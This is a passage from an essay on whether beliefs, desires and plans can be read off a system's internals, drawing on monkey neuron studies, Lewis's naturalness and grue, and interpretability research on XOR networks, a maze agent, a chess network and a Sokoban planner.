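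In one test, the experimenters kept the odds of each instruction even and changed how much juice each movement earned. One neuron fired more when the movement it favoured earned 0.26 millilitres than when it earned 0.09. Of 40 neurons, 62.5% carried significant information about the amount of juice at some point in the trial. In another test, they kept the juice the same and changed how often they instructed each movement, for example from 20% of trials to 80%. Of 20 neurons, 75% carried information about these odds. Both effects were strongest early in the trial, before the monkey knew which way to look. Later, the neurons mostly reflected the movement itself.

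A neuron that signalled only the product of probability and value would respond to both changes, because raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 quadruples the product, and so does offering four times as much juice. Someone who knew only this neuron's firing could attribute the change to the monkey's beliefs, its desires or its planning. Platt and Glimcher considered the possibility that the neurons reflect competing plans for movement, each weighted by its value, and judged it essentially equivalent to their own account. Dorris and Glimcher list several other quantities that researchers have linked to activity in this area, including the intention to move the eyes and the average rate of recent rewards.

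Better evidence would come from two groups of cells that behaved differently. One group would follow how often a movement was rewarded, whatever the reward and however thirsty the monkey was. The other would follow the size of the reward and the monkey's thirst, whatever the odds. If stimulating the first group made the monkey favour one movement for juice, water and food alike, and stimulating the second made it work harder for juice wherever it had to look, we would have two separate causes to label as belief and desire. To exchange belief for desire, an interpreter would then have to multiply one group's signal by a weight and divide the other's by the same weight, although no cell computed that weight.

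Yang and Shadlen (2007) showed monkeys four shapes in succession that together determined the chance that one of two targets would give a reward. Neurons in the parietal cortex appeared to add and subtract these pieces of evidence. But someone would still have to decide which firing rate stands for even odds. Suppose one shape doubles the odds in favour of a target. Odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1, and odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying the odds means adding a fixed amount, so the two sets of odds stay the same distance apart however many shapes appear. The exchange between belief and desire also shifts the whole scale by a fixed amount, so a neuron that adds up evidence could fit either reading.

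We could fix the scale by treating the neuron's firing rate after both targets have given rewards equally often as its signal for even odds. This is sensible, but it assumes that the monkey's beliefs match its experience, which again relies on Charity. If a brain stored only the products of probability and value, recording more cells wouldn't help, because the brain would contain no separate probabilities or values to label.

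### Green emeralds and kangaroo soup

Both readings of Karl's taste in tea make him a sensible man, but Lewis was more concerned about interpretations that make him a very strange one.

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, gives the example of Mary, who orders mushroom soup. Perhaps she wants a mushroom soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and believes she has received one. Nothing she sees could contradict this belief, because the soup is always soup when she looks. If she says she wanted ordinary soup, she may mean the kangaroo kind by "ordinary soup". Lewis argued in 1983 that we could construct such interpretations systematically. If we take two possible worlds in which Mary would see and do the same things, and swap them throughout her beliefs and desires, the new interpretation fits her behaviour and evidence as well as the old one.

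To exclude such interpretations, Lewis appealed to naturalness. Some properties, such as having a certain mass, make the things that share them alike, while others are gerrymandered. The best-known example of a gerrymandered property is Nelson Goodman's *grue*. We can call a thing grue if it is green and first examined before 2050, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald Karl has seen is both green and grue. If he believes that all emeralds are green, he expects those not examined before 2050 to be green, while someone who believes that all emeralds are grue expects them to be blue. Saul Kripke's example was *quus*, an operation that gives the same answer as "plus" for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If Karl has only added numbers below 57, his past sums fit both plus and quus.

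If we knew all the physical facts, we could find out what Karl would answer for 68 and 57, so Kripke's version is easy to rule out. But we could invent a version that differs from "plus" only for numbers too long for Karl to read in a lifetime, about which he has no dispositions. Similarly, Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* uses a version of grue that differs from green only in objects that Karl could never come across. Naturalness is supposed to favour the ordinary interpretation in these cases. The idea that words, too, tend to mean whichever natural property roughly fits their use is called reference magnetism.

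Drobňák (2017) describes the standard reading of Lewis, on which a property is more natural the shorter its definition in terms of fundamental properties. If we start with "green" and "blue", "grue" needs a longer definition than "green", so an interpretation of Karl that uses green ranks higher. But suppose we start with "grue" and "bleen", where *bleen* covers blue things first examined before 2050 and green things otherwise. We then have to define a green thing as one that is grue if first examined before 2050 and bleen if not, so green has the longer definition. Definition length therefore ranks properties only after we have chosen the basic terms, and the same was true of program length for the umbrella agent.

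### Natural words and reasonable minds

Weatherson denies that Lewis thought naturalness directly affects what words mean. Lewis explained a sentence's meaning in terms of its users' beliefs and intentions, and explained those by charitable interpretation. In Weatherson's account, naturalness matters only because it affects what is reasonable to believe. Someone who has seen many green emeralds has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green, but would need more to believe that they are all grue. It is therefore more charitable to attribute the first belief to Karl, which is why his word "green" means green.

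Weatherson also thinks there are two kinds of naturalness. One marks the similarities that matter to physics, and the other marks the properties that we may reasonably generalise from a few examples. Being an electron is highly natural in the physical sense, but nobody could generalise from one electron to the rest without already knowing that. Colours matter little to fundamental physics, but we generalise about them easily. If Weatherson is right, a complete physics wouldn't provide the ranking that interpreters need. They would need a theory of reasonable belief, which is harder to derive from the physical facts.

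Schwarz agrees that naturalness has at most an indirect effect on what words mean, and doubts that Lewis needed it even for minds. In one of Lewis's examples, nobody has a basic craving for a saucer of mud. Mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup, so naturalness can't rule out the craving. Schwarz would instead list specific things everyone knows about people, such as that they don't crave mud and don't expect soup to become a kangaroo. The published version, *Against magnetism*, also argues that there is no evidence Lewis ever held the magnetic view of words, though Schwarz's critics dispute this.

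Schwarz's list shows more clearly where the constraints come from, but it could be very long. It would also work best for Karls who resemble the people we know. A rule that excludes unusual desires is risky for a machine that has to learn an unusual person's values. Lewis's Charity has the same weakness, though he allowed for differences in upbringing.

J. Robert G. Williams has developed Lewis's approach further. One of Williams's objections was that an interpreter who relies on decision theory can't exclude a "bubble" interpretation, on which Karl thinks that events far from his surroundings are very unlikely and doesn't care about them. According to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, Williams's 2020 version tells the interpreter to choose the interpretation that makes the person as responsive to good reasons as possible, not just consistent. On Elliott's description of the theory, the interpreter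 first establishes what Karl perceives and which options he has, then works out his beliefs and desires.

This would exclude kangaroo soup, the bubble and the craving for mud without a list of natural properties, because nobody has good reason for any of them. But the interpreter would need to know what counts as a good reason, so a machine built to discover what matters to Karl would have to start with assumptions about what ought to matter to him. Hattiangadi has also argued that Williams's proposal still leaves Karl's beliefs and desires underdetermined.

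### Who writes the list

Suppose naturalness does bear on interpretation. Lewis thought it was ultimately up to fundamental physics to discover the natural properties. Schwarz doubts that common sense makes physics the final authority on what people believe and want, and it does seem odd that a discovery about quarks could change whether Mary wanted soup.

The definitions would also be extremely long, because wanting to stay dry has no short description in terms of particles. If two women can have the same desire with very different synapses, its physical definition might be a long list of unlike states joined by "or", much like the states that Putnam made from his rock. In *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Williams discusses three replies. Macronaturalism would let some large-scale properties be natural in their own right. Comparative naturalism would rank properties directly, without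 measuring the length of their definitions. Parochial eligibility would use a standard that suits interpreters like us.

The absolute length of a definition may matter less than it seems, because an interpreter only has to compare candidates. However long the definition of "wants to stay dry" is, the definition of "wants to stay dry until 2050 and then to get soaked" adds a date and an exception, so it is longer on any list of basic properties that isn't itself contrived. Naturalness can therefore help an interpreter reject kangaroo soup and grue even if the ordinary and strange candidates would both take volumes to define.

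Naturalness doesn't help with the disagreements that remained after we looked inside the umbrella agent. Being soaked is as natural as being dry, so we can't use naturalness to determine which one she wants. It's also unclear whether liking to have an umbrella with her is a less natural desire than liking to be dry. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that naturalness doesn't separate the probability functions that fit Karl's preferences either. Even if 0.5 is a simpler number than 0.8, it would be absurd to conclude from this that Karl has no idea about the weather.

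The physical facts don't require an interpreter to prefer interpretations that use natural properties. Schwarz raises this problem for grammars, asking why anyone should stipulate that the real one has the most natural meanings instead of the second most natural, or the least. *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams 2010) takes up the related question of whether the rule that assigns meanings to words is a convention. A defender can answer that naturalness wasn't invented just for interpreting minds, since Lewis also used it to say which regularities are laws of nature. *Accept No Substitutes* (Sider 2025) argues against theories of laws that try to do without it. If science needs the distinction between green and grue anyway, an interpreter of Karl may use it too. The preference for natural properties is then a well-supported assumption, but it is still an addition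 to the physical facts about Karl.

### Quantities that two observers must share

John Wentworth and David Lorell have tried to work out which concepts different observers will share, without starting from a list of natural properties. *Natural Latents* (2025) concerns agents who make the same predictions about some observable things but explain those things with different hidden variables, or latents. The question is when one agent can be certain that its latent is a function of the other's, so that translation is possible in principle.

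The theorems show that the guarantee holds if and only if the variable meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the variable accounts for the connection between the observable parts, so once we know its value, learning about one part doesn't help us predict another. Redundancy means that we can work out the variable from either part alone. For example, the paving stones on the left and right sides of a street are usually wet together. Whether it has just rained roughly explains the connection, and we can tell from either side alone whether it rained.

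Suppose we divide Karl's choices between promises into those he makes on weekdays and those he makes at weekends. The products of probability and value pass both tests, because they explain why the two sets of choices agree and we can work them out from either set. The probability on its own fails redundancy, because we cannot tell from any set of these choices whether it is 0.8 or 0.5. Two scientists who predicted his choices equally well would therefore agree on the products, but they might disagree about how likely he thinks rain is.

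The result might change if we also recorded Karl's remarks about the weather and the activity of brain cells that track how often it rains. If one hidden quantity explained the agreement between the cells and the remarks, and we could work it out from either, it would be a good candidate for his belief about rain. Any scientist whose hidden variables explained the same agreement would have that quantity in some form, even without a word for belief. This test improves on a list of natural properties because recordings could show that a proposed belief fails it.

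But the scientists must first agree on their predictions and on which parts of the world to compare. Even then, the theorems guarantee that the scientists can translate between their quantities, but not that they will agree on what those quantities mean. A number and its negative each determine the other, so two scientists could share the quantity behind the umbrella woman's sheltering and wincing and still disagree about whether a high value means that she likes rain or dreads it. The theorems' conditions are also hard for brains to meet. Two brain areas that both carry her wish to stay dry probably also share her tiredness and her level of alertness, so the wish alone doesn't explain the connection between them and fails the mediation condition.

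## Neural networks whose every weight is known

Nobody can read every quantity in a brain, so it is hard to check whether Wentworth and Lorell's conditions hold there. An artificial neural network has no hidden quantities. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of earlier neurons by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a value, its activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Researchers can then read every weight, record every activation, set any neuron to any value and run the same input again. If complete access to a system's internals could settle which parts are beliefs, desires and planning, it should do so here.

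*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which studies these inner workings, and lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems. An explanation in this field usually describes an algorithm that the network carries out and where in the network each step happens.

### Thousands of ways to compute XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's tests single out one explanation. They trained a network small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. It had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

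Researchers can start by finding which part of a network does the computation. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections. They deleted everything outside the circuit and called it perfect if it still computed XOR without error. They then interpreted each neuron in a perfect circuit as a logic gate by choosing which activations to count as 0 and which as 1. An interpretation passed if the gates' calculated outputs always matched the values assigned to the activations.

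Researchers can also start with an algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both", and look for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a possible match, they run the network on one input but give those neurons the activations they would have on another. The network's output should then equal the algorithm's output after the same substitution. Méloux and colleagues accepted a match only if it predicted the output every time.

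A hypothetical network with three neurons shows how several explanations can fit the same network. N1 and N2 each add up the network's two inputs, and N3 is active only if both inputs are 1. The output is ½N1 + ½N2 − 2N3, and we count any output above 0.25 as a 1.

| Inputs that are 1 | N1 | N2 | N3 | Output | Output without N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
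| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The network still computes XOR if we delete either N1 or N2. Together with the full network, that makes three perfect circuits, even if we only delete whole neurons. N1 is an OR gate if we count its activations of 1 and 2 as 1, and an AND gate if we count only 2 as 1, much like Shagrir's gate P. The same is true of N2. In the full network, three of the four combinations of labels pass, because the labels determine the output as long as at least one neuron is an OR gate. In each smaller circuit, the remaining neuron has to be an OR gate. The network therefore has five explanations, three for the full network and one for each smaller circuit.

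Interventions can rule out some other explanations. Suppose someone says that N2 is an OR gate, N1 is an AND gate, and the output is "N2 but not N1". This gives the right answer for every input. But if we turn on one input and set N1's activation to 2, its value when both inputs are on, this explanation predicts an output of 0. The real output is 1 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5, which counts as a 1.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in their XOR network, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 perfect mappings onto the network, with some for each. They ignored interpretations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1, so these totals exclude the ambiguity between AND and OR that comes from relabelling.

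They repeated the search on networks with layers two to five neurons wide. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of one circuit.

Preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not help. In the three-neuron example, the circuit with N1 ties with the circuit with N2. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubted that one extra neuron was a good reason to dismiss an entirely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a symmetry in a network can exchange two minimal explanations. No preference that respects the symmetry can then choose between them. Reversing the signs of the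 umbrella agent's rewards and planner exchanges two explanations in the same way.

The totals overstate the problem, though. In the three-neuron network, either N1 or N2 is enough, and a careful account would mention both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination. If two scientists disagreed only about which of two duplicate circuits held the woman's wish to stay dry, they would still agree about what she wanted. But a disagreement about whether N1 detects "at least one" or "both" is closer to a disagreement about her beliefs.

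A network that has to learn only one simple function also has many spare neurons. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then showed no clear change. Brains use the same cells for many tasks, which is a reason to expect fewer rival explanations. But brains are also vastly bigger than these networks, and larger networks had more explanations. One that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

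### Any algorithm in any network

The number of explanations also depends on how freely we may match a network's activations with the steps of an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of such matches, and notes that researchers have used the approach on weather patterns and human brains as well as on artificial networks. Most researchers look for a step's result in a weighted sum of activations, which is a linear map, but the theory also allows nonlinear maps.

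Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task. Their main assumption is that every layer responds differently to each input, so no information about the input is lost. They also assume that the possible inputs can be put in a list, that some setting of each layer can produce each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

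A layer that responds differently to every input is a complete record of the inputs, much like the input memory Chalmers added to repair Putnam's claim. A complicated enough map can use that record to work out any intermediate result the algorithm needs, so the network only supplies data for the map's computation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that computers can find such maps. In their task, a language model has to continue a text like "Ann and Ben went out. Ben gave a mango to" with the name "Ann". Their algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear, and then picks one. With a sufficiently complicated map, this algorithm perfectly matched even untrained language models, which had random weights and couldn't do the task.

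When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names they had not used to fit them, the match broke down, because the maps had partly memorised the examples. This suggests requiring a map to work on new cases, which is similar to the counterfactual constraint. Linear maps behaved more sensibly, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to conclude that networks store information linearly, but admitted that they couldn't justify this formally. Allowing only linear maps is therefore a structural assumption, though a fairly well-motivated one.

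Researchers using ordinary methods can reach conflicting conclusions about the same network. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit behind one name-finding task in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using 15,840 combinations of settings that other researchers had published. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about where in the network the behaviour arose and how widely it was spread. Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, and two of those statements chosen at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones.

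Among Mahale's circuits of the same size, statements disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. This is evidence that the searches found something real, but it comes from one small model and one task.

Researchers can also test whether two networks work in the same way without first describing how they work. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, reason that if two networks run the same algorithm, variants of one should resemble the other network as much as they resemble each other. They tested this on hand-built networks that used six different algorithms to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each network and scored pairs of networks from 0 to 1. Networks with the same algorithm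 scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the name-finding task. Scores within the families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, and scores between them averaged 0.13, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. A method like this might show that the brains of the two women who want to stay dry work alike, despite their very different synapses, before anyone has labelled either brain. However, it counts two sets of activations as alike if a linear map turns one into the other, and multiplying everything by −1 is a linear map. If one woman's brain stored the worth of everything with the sign reversed, the score would be the same.

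### Moving the cheese

All these studies looked for algorithms. Other researchers have looked in networks for the things we want to find in a brain, such as goals and plans.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that others had trained to steer an agent through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the two, the distance from the cheese to the corner and two measures of the distance from the point of choice to the cheese together predicted the choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

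Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent has more than one goal, and that its surroundings affect which one it pursues. We could also say that it wants only cheese and has a habit of heading for the top right, just as the woman with the umbrella may take it out of habit on days she drives. The same distances would predict its choices under either description.

They then examined the network's activations. Halfway through the network, these form 128 grids, called channels, and each position in a grid corresponds to a part of the maze. They picked out by eye eleven channels that were most active where the cheese was, and replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.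 Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze.

The researchers called these channels representations of a goal. The interventions show that the channels carry a location and that the agent's route depends on it. But if the agent wanted cheese, a belief about where the cheese is would also carry a location and affect the route.

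Another of their experiments supports calling it a belief. They took the activations with cheese in the maze, subtracted the activations without it, and called the difference a cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the activations as the agent moved, the agent mostly ignored the cheese. In an appendix, they report that this often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, although in a few mazes it didn't. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese, though we might expect it to if the vector measured desire.

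A better candidate for a desire would be a quantity that changed how far the agent would go for cheese, wherever the cheese was. Mini and colleagues may have come closer to this with a second vector, for the top right corner. Adding it drew the agent to the corner, and they suggest it raised the corner's priority. But subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there, which is odd for a measure of priority.

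### A winning move that the network doesn't play

A system's predictions and actions are easier to separate in chess. The neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero takes a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. The program also searches possible continuations, but researchers can study the network on its own.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a smaller version of it didn't. Each puzzle had one winning line of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. The researchers guessed that if the network looked ahead, it would store information about the third move, its own move after the opponent's reply, on the square where the moved piece would land.

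To test this, they made a small change to each position and ran the network on both versions. They then copied activations from the altered run into the original run, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Most other squares had much smaller effects, and the largest effect among them in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

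They also found a single number, out of about 1.5 million of its type, that carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting this number to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by at least as much as a drop in probability from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier could identify the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

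Jenner and colleagues chose the label "look-ahead" and guessed in advance where to look. Their interventions confirmed that information about the third move affects the choice of the first. The results don't show whether the network stores that move as a forecast, which we would group with beliefs, or as an intention, which we would group with planning. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network processes information about moves up to seven ahead and considers several lines of play. It can't play them all, so at least some of the stored moves are better described as possibilities than as intentions.

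In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied cases where the network finds a winning move but doesn't play it. They worked out which move each layer would choose if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead seemed to be working. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captured a piece nor gave check.

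The later layers increasingly favoured safe features of a position, such as a well-protected king, over threats. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counteract this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

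As with the woman's umbrella in the garage, more than one account fits the behavior. Perhaps the network wants to win, its second output holds a correct belief that the sacrifice would win, and its planner is biased towards safe moves. Or perhaps it values safety as well as winning, and gives up some chance of winning to be safer. The adjustment shows that the tendency towards safe moves caused the wrong choices, but this is true on both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

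Sandmann and colleagues treat the wrong choices as failures because the target used to train the network would have put almost all the weight on the solution in these positions. This appeals to the network's training history, as teleosemantics does, and it is a good reason to call the tendency a bias. But they couldn't have found this history by examining the network's weights. The tendency also came from training on that target, presumably because safe moves are usually good ones, so calling it an error assumes that the purpose of training counts for more than its result.

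### Arrows on a puzzle board

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The network was built without a separate component for simulating the game, but earlier work had found that it played better when it had extra time to compute before moving.

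They defined an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They then chose two facts about each square that such an agent might use: the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Simple linear classifiers could read both from the network's activations at that square far better than from the board itself.

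If we draw these directions as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found examples in which the routes grew from both ends at once, or changed when the first version would have failed. When they made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the arrows matched its later behavior more closely.

To test whether the arrows affected the agent's behavior, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They changed the activations so that the squares on the short route were labeled "never" and the start of the long route had an arrow pointing along it. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle the long way after these changes and after changes of the same size in random directions.

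| Layer changed | Long path, arrows | Long path, random | Long push, arrows | Long push, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the arrows help produce the agent's route and are not just a by-product of some other process, so "plan" is a natural word for them. But Bush and colleagues defined the arrows by what the agent went on to do, so each arrow is also a prediction, which can be right or wrong. Like Millikan's hen call, it is both a report and a command. A person who came to believe that the short path was blocked would also take the long one, so writing "never" on a square might have given the agent a false belief about the warehouse instead of changing its plan.

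We could try to separate these interpretations with further tests, such as checking whether the altered network still treated the squares of the short path as free when it planned routes for other boxes. If it did, the change would look more like a new plan. This test would rely on the same assumption as the tests on rats, that a belief about a path should affect every decision that depends on the path.

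### Working out a world model from choices

The Sokoban network learned to predict the effects of its moves although it was not explicitly trained to. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, in *General agents contain world models*, suggests that any sufficiently capable agent has to learn something similar. The theorem assumes that the agent accepts many different goals and achieves them almost as often as the best possible agent could. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the chance of an action leading from one state to another never changes. If the goals involve several steps, anyone can estimate these chances from the agent's choices.

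Suppose pulling a lever turns on either a red light or a green one, and we want to know how likely red is. We offer the agent two buttons. With the left button, it wins if at most six of ten pulls give red, and with the right button, it wins if seven or more do. A good agent presses whichever button gives it the better chance. If red comes up 70% of the time, the chance of seven or more reds is 65%, so the agent presses the right button. We then raise the cutoff by one. The left button now wins with at most seven reds, which has a chance of 62%, so the agent switches to the left. An observer who sees the switch at this point can conclude that the chance of red is between about 65% and 74%. More pulls would narrow the range.

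The method works on imperfect agents, but its estimate becomes less accurate as the agent gets worse. Richens and colleagues also proved that the method fails for agents that are good only at goals one step ahead, because such agents can choose well without knowing the probabilities of the outcomes.

The observer in this example knew what the agent was trying to do. Suppose instead that the agent had learned to use "red" for green lights. If green came up 70% of the time, the agent would press the same buttons, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it expected mostly red lights. The observer can tell from the choices that whatever the agent is counting is likely, but not whether it is counting red or green lights.

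Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning starts with a goal and a world model and works out a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy and a world model and works out a goal. Their theorem starts with a policy and a goal, assumes that the planner is close to optimal, and works out a world model. Without the goal and the assumption about the planner, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, because an agent with its goal and its planner both reversed would act the same way.

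The theorem could still be useful with people, because they can follow instructions. If the woman with the umbrella agreed to play the game with the lever, we could work out what she expected of the lights, assuming she understood the rules and was trying to win. A similar game about rain would give us good evidence of her beliefs about the weather. But because we would have given her the goal, her choices in the game would not show what she wanted on her way to work.

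### Neurons with one job

These results would be easier to extend if networks divided into natural parts, each with one job that any competent scientist would recognise. Individual neurons are often not such parts, because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

Some neurons seem to have a recognisable function. Barez and colleagues describe early studies of networks trained on text, in which researchers inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length, although nobody had trained them to.

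The searches for goals and plans also found them in fairly small parts of the networks. Bush and colleagues could read an arrow from the activations at its own square almost as well as from a block of nine squares. Changing a single activation was often enough to send the maze agent somewhere else, and a single number carried much of the chess network's information about its third move. These results would be unlikely if the divisions were as arbitrary as the states Putnam defined for his rock.

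Tidy parts make it easier to agree on where one part ends and what it responds to, but not necessarily on what role it plays. It is already clear what the eleven cheese channels do, and we can still argue about whether they hold a goal or a belief. A neuron that responded only to rain would be no easier to classify, because people have both beliefs and desires about rain. If a neuron had positive activations for one kind of weather and negative activations for another, we could label both clearly and still not know which one the system was trying to avoid.

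The negative results carry over to brains better than the positive ones. The disagreements that remain about the maze agent and the chess network must come from something other than incomplete recordings, because those recordings are complete and anyone can repeat the experiment with one number changed. With brains, a critic can always say that the disagreements will disappear when we have better recordings.

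The positive results depended on things that neuroscientists don't have. The designers of the chess network gave every square its own set of activations, so Jenner and colleagues knew where to look for a future move. The designers also built separate outputs for moves and the chance of winning, so nobody had to find the border between them. The network's weights stay fixed while researchers study them, but a brain's synapses change as it learns, and modulators such as dopamine alter how its circuits behave. Sandmann and colleagues could also look up what their network had been trained to do, whereas most of the evidence about why our ancestors' traits spread is gone.

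Animals do more than these networks, so their behavior gives more evidence about how to divide their brains into beliefs, desires and planning. The chess network produces only moves and an estimate of its chances, so little else could show whether it values safe play or just has a bad habit. A person who keeps playing safe moves might groan on seeing the missed sacrifice, take up a different opening to get over her caution, or say that she would rather lose quietly than win like that.
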